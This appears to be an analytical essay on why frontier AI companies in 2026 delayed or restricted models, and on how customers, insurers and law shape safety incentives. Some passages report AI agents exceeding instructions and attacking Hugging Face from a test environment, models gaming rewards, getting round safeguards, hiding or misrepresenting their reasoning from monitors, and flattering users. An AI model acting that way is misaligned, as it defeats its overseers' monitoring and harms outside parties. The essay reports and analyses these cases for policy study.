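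On 18 November OpenAI called the decision a delay. Its developers had needed more time to bring GPT-6.1 Astra up to internal safety standards, according to Inc. Russia. The word "delay" implies that OpenAI still wanted to sell the model, whereas "shelved" had suggested that the public might never get it.

Altman described the decision as normal. If so, it is less remarkable as an act of restraint, because software companies normally hold back products that fail their tests. But a routine delay could be more valuable than an exceptional one, because a company that treats a failed safety test like any other serious defect doesn't need a crisis or an unusually cautious chief executive to postpone a launch. OpenAI hasn't published a record of how often its models fail these tests and what happens next, so outsiders can't tell whether such decisions are routine.

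### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first restricted who could use it, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). Between mid-October and 18 November, Google rolled out four Gemini 4 frontier models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Limited early access on its own is weak evidence of caution. A company may start with a few customers to look for dangerous behaviour, but it may also want to find ordinary faults, avoid overloading its servers or reward its largest buyers. Anthropic chose cyber defenders as the first users of Mythos, which points to the danger the company was worried about. Without a similar link between the early users and a particular danger, Argon's launch looks much like an ordinary staged release.

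### Anthropic's statement of 30 November

In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei set out several delays and restrictions, including a six-week pause in training and a separate pause on releases with no fixed length. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly describes the six weeks as a pause in releasing a model.

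| What Anthropic holds back | For how long | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller research projects |
| General release of some new frontier models | Until its systems for detecting misuse improve | Sales of models already on the market |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | While it tested the model and strengthened monitoring | Limited internal use |
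| Research use of a new model that advances the frontier, to make later models more capable | 14 days after training | Safety and security work |

Amodei called the training delay a precaution and promised to extend it if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*.

The company is using the delay to work on security, alignment and monitoring. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that it had already moved dozens of people to these areas from its training and inference teams, and was shifting well over a hundred. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing environments to make its models harder to steal. The staff moves matter because the same people might otherwise have spent the six weeks making the delayed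 model more capable, which would have made up some of the lost time.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, makes the best case for scepticism. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, nobody outside will see training begin, and the company alone decides when the work is good enough. Meanwhile, it continued to put out products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September and announcing Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

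That criticism is right about current sales, because a delay to pretraining in November reduces revenue only months later, when the finished model would have gone on sale. The pause on general releases could cost Anthropic money sooner, but the company has not named the models affected or estimated what they would have earned.

Outsiders may be able to check some of this. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. An evaluator with that access could probably see whether staff were using a new model for forbidden research, but this would help the public only if Anthropic let the evaluator publish its findings.

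Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require of every frontier developer. If a company trained a more capable model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would leave 76 days to use each model to develop the next. A 60-day wait would leave 30 days, and a 90-day wait would leave none. Anthropic calls its wait an experiment. It gives staff time for a first look at a new model but hardly slows the cycle in which models help to build their successors.

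### Testing the motives

Five explanations could account for these decisions: the company feared the harm a model might do, the product wasn't good enough to sell, computing power was scarce, the delay was good publicity, or a government was pressing for it. Several can be true at once, but some fit the cases better than others.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best candidate for a product that wasn't good enough. Businesses that give an agent access to their files want it to do only what they asked. An agent that exceeds its instructions could delete a customer's records as easily as it could attack a stranger's website, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix the problem even if it didn't care about strangers. Mythos was different. Anthropic's partners were already using it, and the skill that worried the company was dangerous because it worked. Many customers would have paid for that skill, as they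 would have for the hacking skills that OpenAI kept out of the public version of Astra.

When OpenAI was short of computing power, it froze new Pro subscriptions but let existing subscribers keep using the plan for anything permitted. If it had only needed to save capacity, blocking advanced cyber requests would have been an odd way to do it, since they are a small part of what people ask.

A shortage of computing power can reduce the revenue a company loses by holding back a model. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power, all busy serving an older model that earns $10 million a unit. A new model would take over half the units and earn $12 million on each. Holding it back would cost the company only the difference, $100 million, because the older model would keep earning money on those units. If half the units were idle and only the new model could fill them, holding it back would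 cost $600 million. Anthropic and OpenAI both had more demand than they could easily serve in 2026, so their restrictions were probably closer to the first case. A developer with plenty of spare capacity might find the same decision much harder.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) notes that critics have long accused Anthropic of using frightening scenarios as marketing, or of seeking strict rules to protect its dominance. Amodei acknowledges the accusations of hype in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The 30 November statement did bring the company favourable headlines, and its shares rose about 7% that morning. But Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay.

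A desire for publicity explains the essay better than it explains the delay. Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. Tech Trenches found the passage among the risk factors, where a company seeking praise would be unlikely to put it. Because a false statement in a prospectus can also bring lawsuits, even this critic believes that Anthropic postponed something. The public learned of the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra from a newspaper.

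Government pressure is harder to assess because officials can apply it privately. The timing of some announcements hints at it. News that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra came a day before the White House accord, and Anthropic's essay appeared less than a month after midterm elections in which, Johnson writes, many voters turned against AI. However, Anthropic had disclosed the training delay before the elections, so the results can't have caused the delay. Amodei describes his company's steps as voluntary and unilateral. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks other considerations compelled several of the costly choices that Amodei lists, but he doesn't say which choices or who applied the pressure.

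Fear of harm explains the Mythos restriction best. Anthropic worried about attacks on software, gave the model first to people who defend software, and widened access when it had better safeguards. The other four explanations don't fit that sequence nearly as well. But Anthropic might have done the same if it had feared only harm to itself. If a customer had used Mythos to shut down a hospital, the attack would also have damaged Anthropic's reputation and its plans to sell shares.

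### Ahead or behind

A developer gives up less by holding a model back when no competitor is close behind. If companies hold models back only when they are ahead, customers and the public will get the least protection when competition is fiercest, as the race models predict. The cases below show each developer's competitive position alongside how long it waited to release its model.

| Model | Position among released models | What prompted the delay | How long the company waited |
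|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022 | Near the front, before ChatGPT | A general wish not to speed up AI | Most of a year |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Trying to keep pace with rivals | A warning from safety staff | Days at most |
| Mythos, 2026 | Ahead, by several months according to Amodei | Skill at exploiting software | About four months |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Behind Claude Opus 5.5, in Mowshowitz's judgement | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | Past its planned October release |
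| Anthropic's next model, 2026–27 | Ahead in late October, less clearly so by late November | Precaution | At least six weeks |

In the second case, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei in mid-February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without the right safeguards, might help someone create a biological weapon. The model was days from release, and rivals were rushing out their own, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. Anthropic released it on 24 February and may have resolved the concern by then. Still, it spent days on a possible weapons risk while under competitive pressure, compared with the four months it spent on a cyber risk when it had a lead.

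GPT-6.1 Astra is the main counterexample to the idea that companies hold back models only when they are ahead. OpenAI postponed it in the week after Anthropic released Opus 5.5, when a better model would have been especially useful. The most likely reason is that OpenAI had recently had several public incidents and couldn't risk another, and that customers would not have wanted an agent that ignored its limits. OpenAI may also have been less worried about rivals than its released products suggest, if it had stronger models in reserve.

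The table also can't reliably show which developers are more cautious. The developer in front is usually the first to build a model with a new dangerous ability, and so the first with anything new to withhold. A developer that catches up six months later can argue that the ability is already available elsewhere. The longest delays would then come from leaders even if every company were equally cautious. Better evidence of caution would be a developer that was behind, had built something its rivals had already released with safeguards, and waited until its own safeguards were as good. None of these cases fits, and GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, is closer to the opposite.

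Amodei admits a tension in using a lead this way, because a leading company can do more to pull others towards better practices but also speeds up the field by being ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade if even the industry's best safety practices are far from adequate. On his view, the four months that Anthropic gave up with Mythos should be weighed against however much it sped up its rivals while building its lead. Nobody can measure that speedup, so we can't tell from the delay whether the trade was worthwhile.

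### What employees told Axios

Six days before Amodei's essay, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models, some of which had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests.

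In reinforcement learning, more capable models are better at earning rewards in ways their trainers didn't intend, including by getting around safeguards. Researchers have also relied on reading the reasoning that models write before they act, but according to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes left this reasoning out or misrepresented it. A safety team that depends on this method could then approve a model because its written reasoning looked harmless.

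Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to deploy future frontier models only internally. Researchers and other employees who understood the implications of releasing the models told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer recognized how serious the risks were.

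An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the hardest safety work was still ahead, that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed pretraining to improve security. Both spokespeople largely accepted that there is a problem, but they answered the fear about profits only by pointing to delays their companies had already chosen.

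Axios cites enough sources that it is unlikely to be reporting one disgruntled team's opinion. But the sources are anonymous and come from only two companies, and an article about insiders' fears will tend to quote those who are afraid. Inc. Russia points out that outsiders can't judge the scale of the danger while the models' characteristics remain secret. The Axios report is strong evidence that many insiders are worried, but weaker evidence that the companies have decided, or would decide, to release a model their own staff thought unsafe. In the publicly known decisions so far in 2026, developers have delayed or restricted the models that worried them most.

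### Why an unreleased model can still do harm

Anthropic's spokesperson also told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." For example, the Hugging Face attack involved unreleased models that OpenAI was testing on its own systems, so withholding them from customers would not have protected Hugging Face.

Withholding a model mainly prevents misuse by outsiders. Criminals can't use a model they can't access, and a company can monitor a few thousand employees more closely than hundreds of millions of customers. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI has built a system called Control Room that tracks the computing jobs its models run internally and lets staff stop them quickly.

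Other dangers exist even when a model has not been released. A model that staff use for research may be able to write and run code, read internal documents and start other agents. If it acts outside its instructions, it does so with access no customer would have. A spy or criminal can also steal an unreleased model, which is why Anthropic spent part of its delay protecting the weights. Withholding a model can also make it more likely that a flaw passes unnoticed to its successor, because users and independent researchers sometimes find flaws that the developer missed.

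Keeping a model internal also changes the commercial incentives without removing them. Suppose a withheld model would have earned $2 billion in a quarter, but using it internally lets the company finish its next model two months sooner. If those two months are worth more than $2 billion, withholding the model is more profitable, and the computing power that customers would have used can go to research. The company could then win praise for not releasing a dangerous model while using it to get further ahead. Rivals would find it hard to tell how far ahead it was, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes mutual restraint break down.

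Mills describes a compromise in which companies keep their most powerful models in-house and sell products based on them for business, science or mathematics. This would bring in revenue and give outsiders less direct control over the models. It would also leave a few companies with models that nobody else could use or examine. Altman himself has warned about power concentrating in a single company, according to Free Press Journal.

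Anthropic's 14-day wait addresses the use of new models to build their successors more directly than any other measure these companies announced in 2026. Safety staff can start work with a new model as soon as Anthropic approves it for internal use. They have to run the model to examine it, so a model capable of misleading its monitors would already be running while they decide whether to trust it. The wait therefore protects Anthropic only as well as the test environment does, and OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from inside a test environment.

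## Whether customers, insurers and the law make safety pay

A company that holds a model back because its executives are worried can release it when they stop worrying. Caution would last longer if it also earned money, and there is a serious argument that it does, even if nobody involved is virtuous. A bank that connects an AI agent to its accounts could lose a great deal if the agent misbehaves, so it will pay more to a developer it trusts. The developer spends some of the extra revenue on making its models easier to control, which attracts more banks. Careless rivals have accidents, lose customers and pay damages, and their insurers then charge them more. If a careful company's caution would only lose it sales to a rival, it asks for a law that binds them both.

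### What businesses pay for

Amodei has argued for years that customers reward safety. He told Fortune (2023) that many of Anthropic's early customers were businesses that cared a lot about the model not doing anything unpredictable or making up facts. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, quotes him as saying, "Businesses value trust and reliability." Amodei also thinks selling to businesses gives a developer better incentives than selling to consumers, because consumer companies tend to end up selling advertising and making their products addictive. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) gives the boldest version of his claim, that the controllable models businesses want are also the ones the world needs to avoid disaster.

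Anthropic was selling well to businesses by then. In a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, Anthropic had about a third of the business market, compared with 25% for OpenAI and about 20% for Google. But Menlo invests in Anthropic, and OpenAI disputes the numbers. The figures that the two companies gave their own investors are more reliable. Anthropic reported $3.1 billion in revenue from businesses that build on its models, slightly more than OpenAI's $2.9 billion.

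Neither set of figures shows why customers chose Anthropic. The best direct evidence comes from Nick Johnston of Salesforce, a business software company. He told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed Salesforce to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought its model was more secure. Other buyers gave different reasons. The design company Figma chose Claude because it wrote better code, and Microsoft chose it because it was better at spreadsheets and presentations. The drug company Novo Nordisk used it to cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 15 minutes.

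Anthropic's models were both unusually capable and reputed to be safe, so we can't tell from its sales how much customers would have paid for safety alone. A fair test would compare two models with the same capability and price but different safety. The third quarter of 2026 was a little closer to such a test, because Anthropic had fallen behind on capability while its reputation for caution presumably changed less. Its existing customers mostly stayed, but growth slowed. That suggests capability matters a great deal for winning new business, though the slowdown may have had other causes.

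"Safety" also covers several things a customer might want. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, described the main one to Kahn as "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO* lists continuity, compliance and stable service as what corporate customers depend on. The table compares these demands with one that customers have little reason to make.

| What the customer wants | What the customer gains | What outsiders gain |
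|---|---|---|
| An agent that stays within its instructions | Fewer ruined files and wrong answers | Fewer attacks by agents acting on their own |
| Protection for confidential data | Its secrets stay secret | Privacy for people whose records the customer holds |
| A chatbot that won't embarrass it | No offensive or dangerous answers under its own brand | Less dangerous help through that customer's service |
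| Filters on what the developer's other customers can do | Almost nothing | Protection from criminals with their own accounts |

The first three rows list benefits to outsiders that customers pay for, and Amodei is right that people underrate them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exceeded their instructions, and no business wants to buy an agent that does that. But a bank gains almost nothing when Anthropic stops a stranger from using a separate account to plan a biological attack. If the filter that stops the stranger also sometimes blocks the bank's security staff, the bank would prefer a developer that doesn't use one.

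*AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, from the investor newsletter mhdempsey, is much gloomier. It argues that "safety lost the market" because companies that put speed first won customers, while users rebelled against preachy models. It offers no sales data to support this, and it concedes that the case for selling safety to businesses was weaker before AI agents. Owners have a much stronger reason to pay for reliability in an agent that can move money or delete records than in a chatbot that drafts emails.

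Price may also limit what customers will buy. Kahn found most businesses willing to pay more for a slight gain in accuracy on important tasks, but Claude cost considerably more than rival models, and Chinese developers were giving away strong coding models. Rob Thomas, IBM's chief commercial officer, said a coding tool built only on Claude would probably have been too expensive. As cheaper models become good enough for more tasks, a developer has less spare revenue to spend on protecting people who aren't its customers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei admits Anthropic struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure.

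### How human feedback became a selling point

The clearest case of a safety technique that customers paid for is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train most chatbots. It works roughly like this:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A person chooses the better one.
3. After many such choices, developers train a second model to predict them by giving each answer a score.
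4. They then train the first model to write answers that score highly.

In the usual version, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the answers' scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead for A means about 73%. The formula lets developers use simple choices between answers to score answers nobody has rated.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published an influential version of the method in 2017. They were working on the safety problem that people often can't write down exactly what they want a machine to do. Nobody has a formula for a good backflip, for example, but a person can watch two attempts and say which is better. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 such judgements.

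The method's commercial value became obvious in 2022, when OpenAI applied it to its language models. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. A developer could therefore make a model more popular by training it on people's choices than by making it a hundred times larger. Any company that sold chatbots had a reason to adopt the method, whatever it thought about safety.

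This strongly supports the claim that safety research can pay for itself. The method also made models somewhat safer for outsiders, because the raters choosing answers could reward refusals to help with crimes. But it rewards what raters notice and like. A rater who misses a hidden security flaw in an answer will approve the answer. If raters enjoy flattery, training will produce more of it, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

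By making chatbots worth buying, the technique also brought in money for larger models and gave rivals a reason to enter the market, which its inventors may not have intended. Safety research that makes a product more useful can therefore speed up the race to develop AI.

Anthropic later developed "constitutional AI", which trains a model on a written set of principles. Kahn credits it with part of Claude's better performance. The company also runs separate models that check requests and answers for attempts to get around its rules. These checks use computing power on every request and sometimes block legitimate ones. They protect outsiders well, but businesses have less reason to demand them than to demand a chatbot that follows instructions.

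### Whether accidents drove customers away

An accident can cost a developer money even if no court gets involved. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, says the consequences can include legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and lost trust among businesses. He expects the danger to grow as companies give agents more autonomy and more access to real systems.

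There are clear signs that the incidents of 2025 and 2026 imposed some of these costs. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused training and moved staff and computing power to safety, and it later said that its September pause had put it at a real disadvantage. There is much less evidence that customers left. Demand was so high in September that OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers to its most expensive plan. Amodei acknowledged "similar but less serious" incidents at Anthropic, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Anthropic's revenue still rose 47% that quarter, and its share sale broke records.

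The accidents may have driven away customers even if these companies' sales kept growing. Suppose a company's sales would have grown from 100 to 150 in a quarter, but an accident drives away customers worth 10. Sales still grow to 140. The accident reduced the company's growth by a fifth, but a comparison with the previous quarter would show only a 40% rise.

Comparing the company with a rival is better but can also mislead. If customers worth 10 move from OpenAI to Anthropic after an accident at OpenAI, the gap between the two companies changes by 20, twice OpenAI's loss. If the accident scares customers away from both companies equally, the gap doesn't change, although both have lost money. An outsider who sees only the gap can't tell which happened.

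Share prices would normally help show how investors responded to the incidents, since investors react within hours. But OpenAI remains private, and Anthropic had no public share price until November 2026, after most of the incidents. In the autumn, OpenAI lowered the valuation it was seeking because investors were less keen than it had hoped. They may have been worried about safety, but investors in Anthropic also became more cautious in October, when technology shares were falling generally.

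Even a good daily price can mislead. Anthropic's shares rose on 30 November, when index funds had to buy them, but they had also fallen the week before, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic lost a customer because it kept a safeguard. The US Department of War wanted to use Claude without some of Anthropic's limits, and accused the company of refusing to provide its services for lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In February Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the department's demands, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (2026). The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

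The department also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and government lawyers argued in a March court filing that the company posed an "unacceptable risk to national security". mhdempsey writes that OpenAI got the contract. This is close to a textbook case of a practice that protects outsiders. The people who might have been watched or attacked weren't party to the sale, the buyer wanted fewer limits, and a rival was ready to take the business.

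The contract was worth up to $200 million. On average, Anthropic earned more than that every two days in its second quarter, so it could afford the loss. The wider order and the designation could have cost far more, because they covered other agencies and gave defence contractors a reason to avoid Claude. Investors still put money into Anthropic in late May, at a valuation of $965 billion.

That valuation doesn't show that keeping the limits was good business. Investors were paying for revenue that was doubling every quarter, and they might have paid more for the same company with its government contracts. The episode also isn't a typical test of demand, because an ordinary customer who dislikes a safeguard can take its money elsewhere but can't order hundreds of other customers to leave.

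Anthropic may have gained some advantage in competing for staff. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", supporting Anthropic's limits, and OpenAI called the designation a frightening precedent. Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends on scarce researchers preferring careful employers, and the letter is better evidence of that preference than his own recollections of hiring. But mhdempsey points out that this issue was unusually simple, with a clear moral question and an obvious opponent. Employees are unlikely to organise across companies over how long to test a model for deception.

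### How damages and insurance could change a decision

Courts can give a developer a reason to avoid harming outsiders by making it pay for the harm. In the earlier two-firm example, each accident does 400 of harm to outsiders. A firm liable for all of it would expect to pay damages of 20 if it was careful and 100 if it was fast, so it would slow down.

Insurance complicates this because a fully insured firm doesn't pay the damages. If the insurer can tell careful firms from fast ones, it will charge careful firms about 20 and fast ones about 100, so a firm still saves about 80 by being careful. If it can't tell, it has to charge both the same, and a firm gains nothing from spending more on care. Economists call this moral hazard, and it can leave outsiders worse off than if the firm had no insurance. The usual remedy is a deductible, which makes the firm pay the first part of each loss.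 In this example, a deductible of a little over 60 would be enough to make care worth the expense.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm despite this problem. An insurer can charge risky companies more, inspect them or refuse to cover them, and it can also fund safety research. In some industries insurers have enforced safety codes and lobbied for stricter rules. In others they have set prices too low in order to win business, or taught their customers to treat safety requirements as a formality and hide information.

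Trout finds that insurers can help least when a product harms its buyers, because customers already punish the seller. They can help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, where the market provides little discipline and founders tend to be overconfident. This is encouraging, since customers won't pay for much of this protection themselves, but courts and insurers find these losses the hardest to handle.

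When losses are rare, an insurer has little data to learn from. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and another has a 0.1% chance. The first has a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and the second has a 99% chance. The insurer should charge the first developer ten times as much, but their records will probably look identical. The insurer would have to inspect how each developer works, which requires the kind of access that evaluators are only beginning to get.

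A company has less reason to prevent a disaster if it couldn't pay for the damage, and a court could do nothing at all about extinction. Amodei has warned that misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If Anthropic's agents did $300 billion of damage, the company's $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments would cover less than half. A court could go after the rest of the company, which investors value at well over $1 trillion, but much of that value would disappear after such an accident.

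Sometimes victims can't find out whose model caused the damage. If they can trace only one case in ten, the developer expects to pay for a tenth of the harm. A court could in principle multiply the damages in those traced cases by ten, but then more of the awards would exceed what the company could pay. Open-weight models make tracing harder, since anyone can run a copy without the developer knowing.

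In the largest payment so far, Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had taken from pirated libraries to train Claude. The settlement was about a third of the company's revenue that year, and Kahn writes that Anthropic might have gone bankrupt if it had lost in court. The law can therefore make a developer pay for harm to outsiders. But a hospital attacked with the help of an AI model would have a much harder case than these authors, who had a clear right under copyright, could trace the copies and could sue as a group.

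Families have also sued over the deaths of people who used chatbots. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, announced new safety features after the lawsuits began and agreed to settle several of them. The parents of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine accuse OpenAI of letting ChatGPT help him explore methods of suicide. OpenAI replied that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use. Such lawsuits can change a company's behaviour before any verdict, but a settlement gives other courts no ruling on what care a developer owes.

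Insurance has had less effect on frontier developers than lawsuits. Trout notes that policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, and he doesn't expect a suitable market to form by itself. He wants the government to require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then lose money when another had an accident, so it would have a reason to insist on inspections. He would forbid a developer from meeting the requirement with an insurer it owned alone, since it would only be paying itself.

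The proposal is a sensible answer to moral hazard, though it would not deal with losses larger than all the developers together could pay. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance in this area and could gain from such a market, although it did not fund the research. His evidence on how insurers price catastrophes comes from other fields, including nuclear power, terrorism and cyberattacks.

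### Why a company might want a law against itself

In the two-firm example, each firm would welcome a law that made both careful, but would keep moving fast until the law passed. Executives who ask for regulation while releasing new models every few months may therefore be sincere.

A company may also support a law because it hurts rivals. If one developer already pays for outside testing and its competitors don't, a law requiring everyone to pay raises only the competitors' costs. To tell the two motives apart, it helps to ask whether the rule would make the company do something it doesn't already do. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successor would require more of Anthropic, which plans only to try out a wait of 14 days. A rule that developers publish a safety framework would require nothing new of Anthropic, which has published one since 2023.

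In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, in the newsletter thezvi, counts 1,224 signatures from people at these companies. The signers wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research across the field. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many signers he had spoken to wanted the ability to slow down later rather than a pause.

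A request like that requires very little from the companies now, which probably helped it attract so many signatures. It's still useful, since a government can't enforce a limit on AI development without a way to detect violations. But governments have their own reasons to hesitate. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that investors' expectations about AI support roughly 40% of the value of the stock market. A government that slowed the industry could make many voters poorer before there was any measurable improvement in safety.

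In his September essay, Amodei asked for three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, common standards and limits on pace among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Its evaluators may publish their findings, and the company can remove sensitive information but not conclusions it dislikes. Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Infobae objects that letting people watch AI development is different from slowing it down.

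The second step has a legal problem. If the leading developers agreed to delay their models, customers would have fewer products to choose from and might pay more for the old ones, as they would under a cartel. Infobae reports that Amodei's plan would need an exemption from US competition law. A law that set the pace would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

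### Promises, bills and laws

The controls in the White House accord of September 2026 are voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists dates that officials and the six signatory companies set on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

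Deadlines make the accord easier to check. But each company will hire and pay its own auditor, so an auditor that is too strict could lose the work. And nobody has the legal power to punish a company that misses a deadline. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking a voluntary commitment would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

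In his essay of 30 November, he therefore asked Congress for binding rules. They would require developers to assess the risks of models they use internally as well as those they release, and to let government agencies or licensed outsiders test them. The government could stop a company from training or deploying a model whose abilities had outgrown its safeguards. InfoCom adds that companies would be liable for damage even if they had followed every rule. If compliance protected companies from lawsuits, they would have no reason to deal with dangers the rules had missed. Also on 30 November, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

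Such rules have better prospects than they did a year ago. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects the Democrats to push for legislation when they take control of Congress in January, though Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Abroad, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three American proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

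| Proposal | Who tests the models | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, allow limits on the pace of development, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Require a licence before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Set no binding federal safety standards |

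The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with both pace and harm to strangers. Its liability rule would cover something like the Hugging Face attack, in which nobody had told the agents to break in. If the rule means that victims needn't prove carelessness, it would make developers pay for much more of that harm than ordinary negligence law does. The government could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to come into force. At the pace of 2026, developers could release several generations of models in that time. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also describes politics as slow compared with AI.

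The laws already in force require less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to disclose what they are doing to prevent catastrophes. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will influence policy elsewhere. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attack, secure them and report serious incidents.

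California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in as revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The European law allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter pace. That is comparable to the revenue Anthropic would lose by holding back an important model for a few weeks. California's fine is too small to offset the profit from an early launch, so the state has to rely mostly on the embarrassment that disclosure can cause.

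### Whether the rules protect the companies that want them

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of "regulatory capture", by which he meant frightening the public into supporting rules that Anthropic was best placed to follow. A more careful version of the objection concerns open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate from September 2026 that open-weight models were just over four months behind the best closed American models. Many are Chinese, and they cost much less to use. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American companies began calling for a slower pace just as these rivals were undercutting them.

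Both Loke and Max von Thun, who directs Open Markets Institute Europe, think the companies' fears about safety are genuine, but they object to who writes the rules. Von Thun warns against letting the companies "form a safety cartel". How the rules affect competition depends heavily on their details.

Compliance can cost smaller developers a larger share of their revenue. A hypothetical $20 million audit would cost a company that earns $500 million a year 4% of its revenue, but would cost Anthropic only about 0.03%. A rule that covered every developer would therefore favour the largest. SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid most of this effect by applying their main duties only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, Lawfare explains. Anthropic's own proposal for federal rules would also cover only large developers that train very large models, The Decoder reports. Start-ups say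 these exemptions don't spare them the extra work. They may be right if, for instance, large customers start demanding the same paperwork from everyone.

An American company that wanted only to protect its market would do better to oppose limits on pace, because they could shrink its lead. If open-weight developers are four months behind, a wait of 60 to 90 days could let these cheaper rivals close half to three-quarters of the gap, unless they depend on copying the leaders.

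The objection is much stronger for the other measures on Amodei's list. He wants the United States to block shipments of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to foreign data centres and act against companies that train models on the outputs of other companies' models. OpenAI supports three of the same export bills. These measures would slow the rivals that are undercutting both companies. Amodei argues that a larger American lead would give developers room to be careful, which is consistent with the race models. But the measures would widen the lead immediately, and Congress hasn't passed the law that the extra care would depend on.

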